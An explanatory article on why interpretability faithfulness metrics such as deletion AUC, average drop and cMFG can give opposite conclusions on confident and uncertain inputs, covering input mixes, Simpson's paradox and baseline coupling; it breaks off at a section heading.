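# Why interpretability evaluations can reach opposite conclusions on confident and uncertain inputs

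## What explanation metrics measure and what it means for a conclusion to flip

Interpretability research studies how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of numbers set automatically during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a model labeled a photograph "sheep" or a loan application "deny", so researchers have built methods that explain individual outputs. Two methods often give different explanations for the same output, so researchers have also built metrics to score the explanations.

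Studies usually report an explanation metric as a pooled result, a single figure computed over all test inputs. The conclusion can flip when the same inputs are split by how confident the model was. The method that scored best overall may score below another on the uncertain inputs, or a monitoring tool that met its required threshold overall may miss it on the inputs where the model was most confident. Some of these reversals reflect real differences in how the model processes confident and uncertain inputs. Others result from how the metric is calculated and would appear even if the model processed all inputs the same way. Telling the two apart requires some familiarity with what the metrics compute.

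### Attribution and faithfulness

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a line in a loan application) by how much it contributed to the model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow. Their method repeatedly covers random patches of the photograph, records the classifier's score for "cow" each time, and gives high attribution to the pixels that were visible when that score was high. It attributed the "cow" output to the one black sheep, which the classifier had mistaken for a cow, possibly because its training photographs contained few black sheep.

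Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relied on, whether or not the model was right. The map of the black sheep is useful because it is a faithful account of a mistake. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who is sure a patient has influenza while a model predicts meningitis. An attribution that picks out "fever" and "stiff neck" might persuade the doctor to reconsider, but if the model had relied on something else in the record, the doctor would be reconsidering for a bad reason. The law can also require faithfulness. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an application must state the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring those reasons to match the factors the model actually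 scored.

Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a true list of the model's reasons to compare an attribution against. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that checking whether the attribution falls inside a human-drawn outline of the important object tests agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and an attribution that highlights the road would then describe the model correctly but be marked wrong because the road is outside the outline.

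The usual alternative is a removal test. If the attribution has found the parts of the input the model relied on, removing them should quickly lower the model's score for its original answer. The tester ranks the parts from most to least important, removes the top one, and records the new score, then removes the next part as well, and so on. If the model first answered "sheep", the tester keeps recording the score for "sheep", even if the model now scores "dog" higher on the damaged picture.

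### One deletion curve by hand

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "sheep". This starting score, written f0, is the model's score for its answer before anyone removes part of the photograph. An attribution method has divided the photograph into three regions and ranked them.

| Regions removed | Score for "sheep" | Drop from the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| The most important | 0.5 | 0.4 |
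| The two most important | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.475 |

Plotting the middle column against the share of the picture removed gives the deletion curve. Its average height, 0.425, is the deletion AUC (area under the curve), the metric that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. A good ranking makes the curve fall early and leaves little area under it, so researchers treat a lower deletion AUC as a sign of a more faithful ranking. The right-hand column gives the average drop, 0.475, and here a higher value counts as more faithful. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced this measure as the AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve.

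Now suppose a worse method ranks the same three regions in the opposite order, and the scores run 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1. The deletion AUC is 0.575 and the average drop is 0.325, so the first method does better on both metrics. The metrics must agree because, for any one input, the two figures add up to the starting score, here 0.9, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. This agreement is guaranteed only between methods tested on the same inputs.

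Samek and colleagues count the untouched input as a step, as the table does, but Edin and colleagues leave it out, which would change 0.475 to 0.633. Either convention is fine as long as it is used consistently within a comparison.

The choice of filler, meaning whatever replaces a removed part, matters more. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value, Samek and colleagues filled small squares with random values, and Edin and colleagues, who work with text, swapped words for a placeholder. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran more than fifteen attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods by deletion depended heavily on the filler. They also proved that this problem arises even when the model is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, where one family of methods is optimal if the filler is zero and a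 different family is optimal if the tester adds random noise.

The raw scores have no fixed scale either. Edin and colleagues built two toy models, each a weighted sum of four inputs, so the perfect attribution is known. One model spreads its weight fairly evenly, and the other puts 0.7 on a single input. The perfect attribution scores an average drop of 0.75 on the even model and 0.90 on the lopsided one. They also tested real language models and found that, on the same dataset, the best attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. It also varied between inputs. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best attainable for the first model but poor for the second. Two groups of inputs may differ in the same way, which makes their raw scores hard to compare.

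Removal is also only one way to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in a common form. Some test whether removing the highlighted parts lowers the score, some whether the highlighted parts alone can keep it high, and others whether the attribution values predict the size of each change. Working through three of the metrics, they showed that any two of them can give the better score to opposite explanations of the same output. They attribute this disagreement to differences in what the metrics test, not to measurement error. An attribution does not specify what it claims, so each metric tests a different claim. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments with eight metrics on attributions that explain a model's uncertainty.

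### Confidence, correctness and difficulty

Confidence is the probability or score the model gives its own answer, whether or not the answer is right. Image classifiers routinely output one. With a language model, researchers either read the probabilities it assigns to successive words or ask it to state its confidence as a number. In a removal test on a classifier, the starting score is often the model's confidence.

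Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so large differences in evidence become small differences in probability near either end. Many researchers use log-odds instead, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.99 about 4.6. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. The credit procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, divides an applicant's log-odds of default among the possible reasons. Picard and colleagues define deletion on logits, the raw numbers a network computes before converting them to probabilities, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used probabilities. "The deletion score" may therefore refer to drops on different scales in different papers.

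A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), modern networks are usually overconfident.

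*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of poor calibration. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, chose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and stated a probability for each before attempting it. Such forecasts are closely related to confidence in a finished answer, but not identical to it. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The calibration error was 0.513. The probabilities still ranked the problems better than guessing would. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one, was 0.714, where guessing gives 0.5. Splitting inputs into a confident and an uncertain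 group depends on this ranking, so a badly calibrated model can still sort its inputs sensibly.

Stated confidence may also fail to track correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models' guesses about writers' ages, the correlation between the two was 0.119 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three other models, which were more confident when wrong. DeepSeek V4 always gave a confidence so close to 88 out of 100 that splitting its answers into high and low confidence would have sorted them by little more than noise. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

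In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models labelled their confidence as high, medium or low. The labels did not predict which answers were right, but for the leading commercial models they did predict how much a model's explanation of itself helped others anticipate its behaviour. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

Difficulty is different again, because it depends on the problem and on everyone who might attempt it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of a panel of eight language models that gets a problem wrong. One of the paper's examples shows that a model can solve a hard problem without answering it consistently. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly solved a competition problem that three quarters of the panel missed. When given the same problem in seven other forms, it chose the right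 option twice, chose a wrong one three times, and gave no readable answer twice.

How closely confidence tracks difficulty depends on how confidence is measured. Bao and colleagues found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, inconsistency across rewordings correlated with difficulty at 0.56 and 0.53, while uncertainty computed from word-by-word probabilities correlated at only 0.26 and 0.24. When they kept only the problems a model had answered correctly, the average correlations were 0.49 for inconsistency and 0.14 for word-level uncertainty. On this evidence, a study that divides its inputs by word-level probabilities and calls the groups "easy" and "hard" is mostly mislabelling them.

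### Three ways a conclusion can flip

The classifier's scores on the sheep photograph were 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a deletion AUC of 0.425 and an average drop of 0.475. On a second photograph, where the same classifier is unsure, the scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a deletion AUC of 0.25 and an average drop of 0.15. The uncertain photograph has the more faithful explanation by deletion AUC, where lower is better, but the confident one does by average drop, where higher is better. A trend flip occurs when two metrics disagree in this way about which group of inputs a method explains better. Only one explanation method is involved, and the disagreement is no reason to prefer another. The conditions for a flip also occur outside toy examples. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) found that deletion AUC rose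 with the starting score.

In a ranking flip, the metric stays the same but two methods change places between groups of inputs. Suppose method A has a deletion AUC of 0.40 on confident inputs and method B has 0.45, while on uncertain inputs A has 0.22 and B has 0.18. Lower is better, so A wins on confident inputs and B wins on uncertain ones. This is a stronger finding than a difference in the size of A's lead. Any difference between groups in the size of an effect is an interaction; if the effect changes sign, it is a crossover interaction, which trial statisticians call qualitative. A smaller lead doesn't change which method to choose, but a reversal, if it is more than chance, means choosing different methods for different inputs.

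A verdict flip requires only one tool and a pass mark. For example, developers might plan to deploy a detector that flags a language model's errors if its AUROC reaches 0.80. If it scores 0.88 where the model was uncertain and 0.71 where it was confident, it passes in the first group and fails in the second. The size of the gap also matters, because scores of 0.81 and 0.79 would produce a verdict flip too, but one that depended more on the choice of pass mark than on the detector's performance.

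### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with results that differ between groups of patients, mostly in randomised clinical trials. They randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group, then measure an outcome they chose in advance. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome is evidence of the treatment's effect. A subgroup analysis repeats the comparison among one type of patient, such as those over 65, to see whether the treatment works differently for them. Researchers need an interaction test to decide whether the results from two subgroups really differ. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the 30 items that a trial report should contain, including a table of patients' characteristics at the start and a clear separation of planned subgroup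 analyses from those thought of afterwards.

The parts of a trial map onto the evaluation of explanations as follows.

| Clinical trial | Evaluation of explanations |
|---|---|
| Patient | Input |
| Treatment | Explanation method |
| Outcome | Metric, such as deletion AUC |
| Baseline characteristic, such as age | Confidence |

A baseline characteristic has to be fixed before treatment starts, or the treatment may have affected it. Confidence on the unmodified input meets that condition. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses the number of editable operations in each problem as a proxy for difficulty, which also meets the condition because it is fixed before any model answers. Keeping only the problems a model answered correctly is riskier, because that selects them based on something that happened during the experiment.

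The analogy with medical trials is inexact in a way that helps the researcher, because every input can receive every explanation method. A patient in an ordinary trial gets one treatment, so nobody learns how that patient would have done on the other. The nearest medical design is the crossover trial (unrelated to a crossover interaction), where each patient takes both treatments in turn, but the first treatment may still be affecting the patient when the second begins. Methods A and B avoid this problem because both can start from the same clean copy of an input. The researcher can therefore compare them input by input without random assignment.

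That advantage applies only to comparisons between methods. Researchers don't assign confidence to inputs, just as they don't assign age to patients, and uncertain photographs may also be darker, more cluttered or drawn from rarer classes. Confidence also differs from age because it often enters the outcome directly. This is more like a trial that groups patients by their initial blood pressure and then judges the drug by how far their blood pressure fell.

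## How the mix of inputs decides a pooled result

A pooled result can depend on the share of test inputs in each confidence group, even when the metric doesn't use confidence. Two laboratories can test the same explanation methods, measure the same gaps between them within each group, and still name different winners because one test set has more uncertain inputs.

### The pooled lead as a weighted average

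Suppose researchers score methods A and B on the same 1,000 inputs, using a metric on which higher is better. On the 800 inputs where the model is confident, A leads B by 0.05 on average. On the 200 uncertain inputs, A trails by 0.10. To get the pooled lead, multiply each group's lead by that group's share of the inputs and add the results:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02

If u is the share of uncertain inputs, A's pooled lead is 0.05 − 0.15u, so A wins overall when u is below one third and B wins when it is above. In a set of a thousand inputs, raising the number of uncertain ones from 333 to 334 turns a very slight lead for A into one for B, even though the methods and the model are the same.

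The mix of inputs can change which method wins only if there is a crossover interaction, meaning that each method leads in one group. If method A led by 0.05 in one group and 0.01 in the other, its pooled lead would fall between those two values whatever the mix. This holds for any metric that is an average over inputs. AUROC is calculated from pairs of inputs, and some pairs contain one input from each group, so the pooled AUROC has to be calculated separately.

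*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods that search for instructions an AI agent can load. Its test set contains 411 queries of one type, 774 of a second and 50 of a third. The researchers varied the weights of the two larger types without changing any predictions. A method that merges several ranked lists came first when the 774 queries had no weight, and a method that re-sorts the results with a separate model came first when they had half the weight or more.

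### Simpson's paradox

The reversal between A and B is not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a comparison in which one option does at least as well as the other overall but no better in any group, with a strict difference either overall or in every group. Method A leads on confident inputs, so the reversal doesn't meet that definition. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any case in which some groups agree with the overall result and others oppose it, so A and B would qualify.

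*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) includes a medical example that meets the strict definition. In a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments, with 350 patients on each, treatment 1 succeeded in 83% of cases and treatment 0 in 78%. Yet treatment 0 did better among patients with small stones, by 93% to 87%, and among those with large stones, by 73% to 69%. Treatment 1 had the higher overall success rate because 270 of its patients had small stones, compared with 87 on treatment 0, and both treatments succeed more often on small stones.

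This cannot happen when two explanation methods are scored on the same inputs. Both methods then have the same share of confident and uncertain inputs, so A's pooled lead is the weighted average from the previous example. If A trails in both groups, both terms in that average are negative, so A also trails overall.

Even when A and B are tested on the same mix of inputs, pooling can shrink A's lead over B without reversing it if success rates are compared in log-odds. Suppose A succeeds on 0.9 of confident inputs and B on 0.5, while on an equal number of uncertain inputs the rates are 0.5 and 0.1. The log-odds differ by 2.20 in each group, but the pooled rates are 0.7 and 0.3, whose log-odds differ by only 1.69. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other common measures, including the plain difference in rates, that do not behave this way when the mixes match.

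The mix of inputs can distort comparisons between models more, because two models can differ in confidence on the same input. In the following example, the score is the share of explanations that pass a faithfulness test.

| | Confident inputs | Uncertain inputs | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 on 900 | 0.40 on 100 | 0.76 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 on 300 | 0.45 on 700 | 0.57 |

Model 2 scores 0.05 higher in both groups but 0.19 lower overall. If both models were tested on an even mix of the two groups, model 1 would score 0.60 and model 2 would score 0.65.

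Which comparison to believe depends on why the mixes differ. If the researchers tested model 1 on daylight photographs and model 2 on night scenes, the pooled gap mostly reflects the photographs, and it is fairer to compare the models at a common mix. But if both models received the same 1,000 photographs, the mixes differ because model 2 was unsure about many that model 1 was confident about. The two "confident" groups then contain different photographs, so the pooled scores are the sound comparison, and model 1's explanations passed more often on the same set. The group scores are still useful to someone who has an output from one of the models and wants to know how far to trust its explanation. To compare the models group by group, researchers need to split the inputs the same way for both, such as by the number of steps in a problem or the confidence of a third model.

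Splitting the data by more factors may not settle the conclusion. Dai and Wang proved that for any number of factors, there can be data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added. Several reversals may also be the same finding. In the real datasets that Yang and colleagues searched, 20.3% to 47.8% of the Simpson's paradoxes were redundant, for instance because two attributes divided the records in the same way. If nearly all the uncertain photographs were taken at night, a reversal by confidence and a reversal by time of day are probably the same reversal.

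### Filters that change the mix

Researchers also change the mix when they filter inputs before computing a metric, for example by keeping only those the model answered correctly. With 600 confident and 400 uncertain inputs, method B leads method A by 0.01 overall. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the confident inputs and 40% of the uncertain ones. The filter then leaves 540 confident and 160 uncertain inputs, and A leads by 0.016 if the gap between the methods within each group stays the same.

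*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* gives a formula for what this filter does to a single score. Let F be 1 when a response passes the faithfulness test and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when the model's original answer is correct. Then

score on correct answers − score on all answers = Cov(F, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(F, C), is the share of responses that are both faithful and correct, minus the share expected if faithfulness and correctness were unrelated. The formula is purely algebraic, so it holds regardless of why the two might be related.

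The paper's largest experiment gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3. A response counted as faithful if the model reached the new correct answer after the researchers changed an intermediate value. The model was faithful on 507 problems, correct on 515, and both on 299. The covariance between faithfulness and correctness is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038. Dividing this by 0.515, the share of correct answers, gives 0.074. Dropping the wrong answers raised the faithfulness score by that amount, from 0.507 to 0.581.

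Part of that rise came from a shift towards short problems. The filter kept 86 of the 115 problems with one editable operation but only 31 of the 103 with eleven, and the model was faithful on 92% of the one-operation problems and 55% of the eleven-operation problems. Differences between problems of different lengths accounted for only 42.8% of the rise (uncertainty interval about 27% to 69%), and reweighting the surviving problems by length removed 23% to 34% of it. Knowing how a filter changed one visible feature of the mix is therefore not enough to undo the filter's effect.

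The filter can also change rankings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest of the four imperfect models when all answers were counted (0.555), but came third when only correct answers were counted (0.579, behind 0.586 and 0.581). Those gaps are too small to show which model is better. A simulation in the same paper produced a much larger reversal, in which one model went from 0.450 to 0.504 and another from 0.700 to 0.308. The simulation assumed that the models sometimes reach answers by shortcuts, but the researchers did not detect shortcuts in the main experiments. They recommend scoring every answer where possible, and otherwise stating which answers the score covers.

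Some filtering is unavoidable with object detectors, because a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no output to explain. Florez-Zela started with 6,000 pedestrians from each of two collections of driving video, PIE and JAAD. He removed those the detector had missed or located badly, which left 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. He set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.001 to keep weak detections. A threshold of 0.284 would have removed a third of the remaining pedestrians in PIE and more than a third in JAAD.

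The two collections are also harder to compare because "low confidence" covers a different range in each. Florez-Zela divided each collection into thirds by confidence, and the lowest third ended at 0.284 in PIE but at 0.164 in JAAD.

### Choosing the weights

Every pooled figure uses weights, even if nobody chose them. If the group results for A and B stay the same, changing the weights changes the lead as follows.

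| Weights | Share on uncertain inputs | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| The most confident inputs only | 0% | +0.05 |
| The benchmark's own mix | 20% | +0.02 |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | −0.025 |
| A deployment with many hard cases | 60% | −0.04 |
| The group where A does worst against B | 100% | −0.10 |

By default, a pooled result uses the benchmark's own mix of inputs, which may not resemble any real use. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, says that its pooled accuracy describes the cases it released, not the patients a deployed system would see.

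Deployment weights are the natural choice for a developer with a particular use in mind. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers add scores weighted for a few standard deployment settings. Such weights require data on how people use the system, and data from one service may not suit another. The paper notes that even Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit questions and vote on the answers, reflects the people who visit it. The mix of confident and uncertain inputs also has to come from the model that will be deployed, because a different model would be unsure about different inputs.

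*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures the mismatch between a benchmark and its intended use as the average distance inputs would have to move along a difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's distribution into that of the intended use. If nothing is known about the intended use, it recommends spreading the weight evenly over the scale. This default is reasonable but not fully neutral, because the result depends on which scale is used. For example, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 fall in the same band when the probability scale is divided into ten equal bands, but in log-odds they are about as far apart as 0.5 and 0.91.

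Some researchers also argue for concentrating on one end of the confidence range, though they differ on which end. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) evaluates only the 10% of a model's reasoning samples in which the model is most confident, on the grounds that people would trust those most. Florez-Zela regards the low-confidence detections as the ones that matter for safety. Both positions are defensible, since a confident mistake can mislead a user and a low-confidence detection may be a pedestrian the car is about to overlook. Filtered scores are harder to compare across models, because each model's most confident samples may come from different problems.

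Judging a method by its worst group protects the people or cases in that group, whatever the mix of inputs. It also makes the result noisier, because the worst of several small groups will often look worse than it is. Scores must also be comparable across groups, and raw deletion AUCs may not be, as the earlier example of confident and uncertain photographs showed.

### Equal weight for each confidence band

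A measure of how well language models put their uncertainty into words shows both the benefit and the drawback of equal weights. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared a model's internal confidence, C, with the decisiveness of its wording, D. They estimated C by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers contradicted each other. Wording is "faithful" when it matches the internal confidence, and a single statement scores 1 − |D − C|.

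A plain average of these scores rewards a model for being confident. If a model always sounds certain, D is always 1 and each score equals C, so the average is the model's mean confidence. If 910 of its 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 90 are spread evenly over 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.85, the model scores 0.905 without ever expressing doubt.

Yona and colleagues proposed the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) as a remedy. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as sorting the responses into ten equal bands of confidence, averaging the scores within each band, and then averaging the ten results. The model that always sounds certain now gets 0.5. Calibration error also depends on how the confidence groups are weighted, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression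 in LLMs* (2026) compares cMFG to a version of calibration error that weights them equally.

According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically have a cMFG between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. That reading of 0.5 is right for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that always sounded exactly half sure would score 0.75, although its wording would be just as uninformative. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its confidence at all.

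Equal weights also cause trouble when a band is empty. A model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 leaves six of the ten bands without data, and the researcher has to invent values for them or accept an unstable result. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant, cMFG*, that avoids this. It sorts the responses by confidence, cuts them into groups of equal size, and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers. This gives an even average over the range of confidence that the model uses.

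But that range differs between models, so cMFG* brings back some of the problem that cMFG was meant to solve. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5 if its confidence ran from 0 to 1, and 0.8 if it ran from 0.6 to 1. A high confidence range may have helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.914 on competition mathematics in one of the tests by Gani and colleagues, with an average confidence of 0.943 and an average decisiveness of 0.974. It would be fairer to compare two models only over the range of confidence they share, and to report how much of each model's output falls outside it.

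### The case for and against the pooled figure

A pooled figure is more stable than the figure for either group because it uses all the data. If scores vary equally in both groups, the standard error for 200 inputs is about 2.2 times that for 1,000. The pooled figure also suits a developer who must choose one method for all inputs. If the weights match the intended use, A's pooled lead is the average benefit of choosing A.

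Rankings also often stay the same when the weights change. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of weights, fixed in advance, to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The first weighted all subjects equally, the second weighted all questions equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed but their order did not. In *AcuityBench*, weighting each level of urgency equally lowered every model's accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last.

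The middle of a ranking is less stable. Removing one source of cases from *AcuityBench* moved a model by as many as five places. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways, repeated this 100 times, and found that two models could change places even when the leaderboard changed little overall. None of these studies weighted inputs by confidence, and all compared whole models, some of which are better than others at almost everything. Two explanation methods with similar pooled scores are more likely to change places than models that differ that much.

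The argument from a single decision also fails if the developer can use both methods. The model's confidence is available before anyone computes an explanation, so the developer could use A for the 800 confident inputs and B for the 200 uncertain ones. The average score would be 0.02 higher than with A alone and 0.04 higher than with B alone. That gain may or may not justify maintaining two methods, but the pooled result doesn't show that the option exists.

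A more serious objection is that large effects can cancel out. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless invented words before exam questions. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth. Because selecting the worst tenth exaggerates the damage, the 19.7-point figure already excludes an estimate of the fall that chance alone would produce.

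Splitting the questions by confidence might not have revealed this. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about the original question correlated modestly with the size of the change (0.21) but was almost unrelated to its direction. Gains and losses could therefore cancel within the uncertain group as they did overall, and finding them would require comparing results question by question.

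## When the metric contains the model's confidence

Reversals can come from the metric as well as from the mix of inputs. Many explanation metrics depend partly on the model's confidence, because a removal test starts from the model's score on the unaltered input, f0. When researchers split inputs by confidence and then compare deletion scores, those scores partly reflect the difference in confidence that defined the groups.

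### How the starting score limits the result

Suppose an attribution works equally well on two photographs, in the sense that the score during removal averages a quarter of its starting value on both. The first photograph starts at 0.8, so its deletion AUC is 0.20 and its average drop is 0.60. The second starts at 0.4, so its deletion AUC is 0.10 and its average drop is 0.30. Both figures grow with the starting score f0, but lower is better for deletion AUC and higher is better for average drop. As in the earlier trend flip, the attribution therefore looks better on the uncertain photograph by deletion AUC and better on the confident one by average drop.

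Deletion AUC and average drop add up to f0, so if the confident group's mean f0 is higher by d and its mean deletion AUC is higher by a, its average drop must be higher by d − a. The two metrics disagree about which group has the better explanations whenever a is between 0 and d. If d is 0.4, for example, they disagree whenever the confident group's mean deletion AUC is higher by less than 0.4. Comparing methods on the same inputs avoids this problem because every method starts from the same f0.

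Other faithfulness metrics also contain the starting score, f0. Insertion AUC starts from a blurred picture and records the score as the tester restores the most important parts, so its curve ends at f0 instead of starting there. Comprehensiveness is the loss of score after removing the highlighted parts, and sufficiency is the loss after keeping only those parts. If each step leaves or restores the same fraction of f0 for every input, all three metrics scale in proportion to f0.

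| Metric | Better when | Confident inputs appear |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC | Lower | Worse explained |
| Average drop | Higher | Better explained |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | Better explained |
| Insertion AUC | Higher | Better explained |
| Sufficiency | Lower | Worse explained |

The other end of the curve matters too, because a model doesn't always give a blank input a low score. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the words of a phrase from a positive film review one by one, starting with the most important. The classifier's score for "positive" fell from 99.1% to 71.7% after three words, then climbed back to 94.8% when only one word was left. No ranking of the words could have brought the end of that curve near zero. If the classifier scores most nearly blank text this way, its score for "negative" on a negative review would end near 5% and could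 show a much larger drop.

Crothers and colleagues used a metric that counts how many words must be masked before the answer changes. This metric also depends on confidence, since a confident answer usually takes more masking to change. They tested it on Wikipedia comments, about 91% of which were inoffensive, and masking words in an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. One model kept its answer throughout the masking for 86% of comments and another for only 9%, although the two were almost equally accurate. Crothers and colleagues concluded that such metrics can be used to compare explanations of one model but shouldn't be used to compare models.

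### Change and baseline in medicine

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether patients who start out worse improve more. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, define mathematical coupling as one variable being part of another. In their example, many trials of blood pressure drugs found that patients with the highest initial pressure had the largest falls, and researchers inferred that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

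Oldham worked out the size of the problem in 1962. As Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, recount, he showed that two unrelated measurements with similar spread each have a correlation of about 0.71, positive or negative, with the difference between them. The derivation is short. Let X be the first measurement and Y the second, both with standard deviation σ. The covariance of X with X − Y is σ², and the standard deviation of X − Y is √2 × σ, so

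correlation = σ² / (σ × √2 × σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Average drop is the model's confidence, f0, minus the deletion AUC. Even if f0 and the deletion AUC were uncorrelated and had equal variance, average drop would have a correlation of 0.71 with f0, so confident inputs would seem to have better explanations.

In practice f0 and deletion AUC are related. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, give the general formula, which for a removal test becomes

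correlation of f0 with average drop = (s0 − r × sA) / √(s0² + sA² − 2 × r × s0 × sA)

Here s0 and sA are the standard deviations of f0 and deletion AUC, and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.8 and deletion AUC varies half as much as f0, the result is 0.89. Both metrics then rise strongly with confidence, so explanations of confident inputs tend to score worse on deletion AUC and better on the other metric.

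Hope and colleagues examined a claim that most stroke patients regain about 70% of their lost function. Some studies reported that initial impairment explained more than 90% of the variation in recovery. To show how a limited scale could contribute to such figures, they simulated patients who all gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, with any score above 66 cut back to 66. Initial score and measured gain had a correlation of −0.90, although everyone's underlying gain was the same. When they shuffled the final scores among the patients, which removed any link between a patient's initial and final scores, the correlation was still −0.88. Model scores have a similar limit at the bottom, since a detection score that starts at 0.05 cannot fall by more than 0.05, however good the explanation is.

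Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) defended the stroke finding in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. They accepted that coupling makes zero the wrong correlation to compare against, but argued that coupling doesn't prove the relationship false. They tested the data against the correlation that would appear without any real effect, then compared rival accounts of recovery by how well each predicted outcomes for patients held out of the analysis. They agreed that limits on the scale need separate treatment.

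In removal tests too, a strong correlation between deletion AUC and f0 isn't evidence for or against confident inputs having worse explanations. Scoring random rankings of the same inputs is a useful check. If their deletion AUC rises with confidence as steeply as the attribution's does, the rise probably provides little information about the attribution.

Oldham's own remedy works less well here. He proposed correlating the change with the average of the two measurements, which gives a correlation of zero when both have the same spread. But removing most of a picture pushes nearly all scores towards the same low value, so the spread usually shrinks whether the ranking is good or bad, and Oldham's test would find an effect almost every time.

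### Florez-Zela's audit of pedestrian detection

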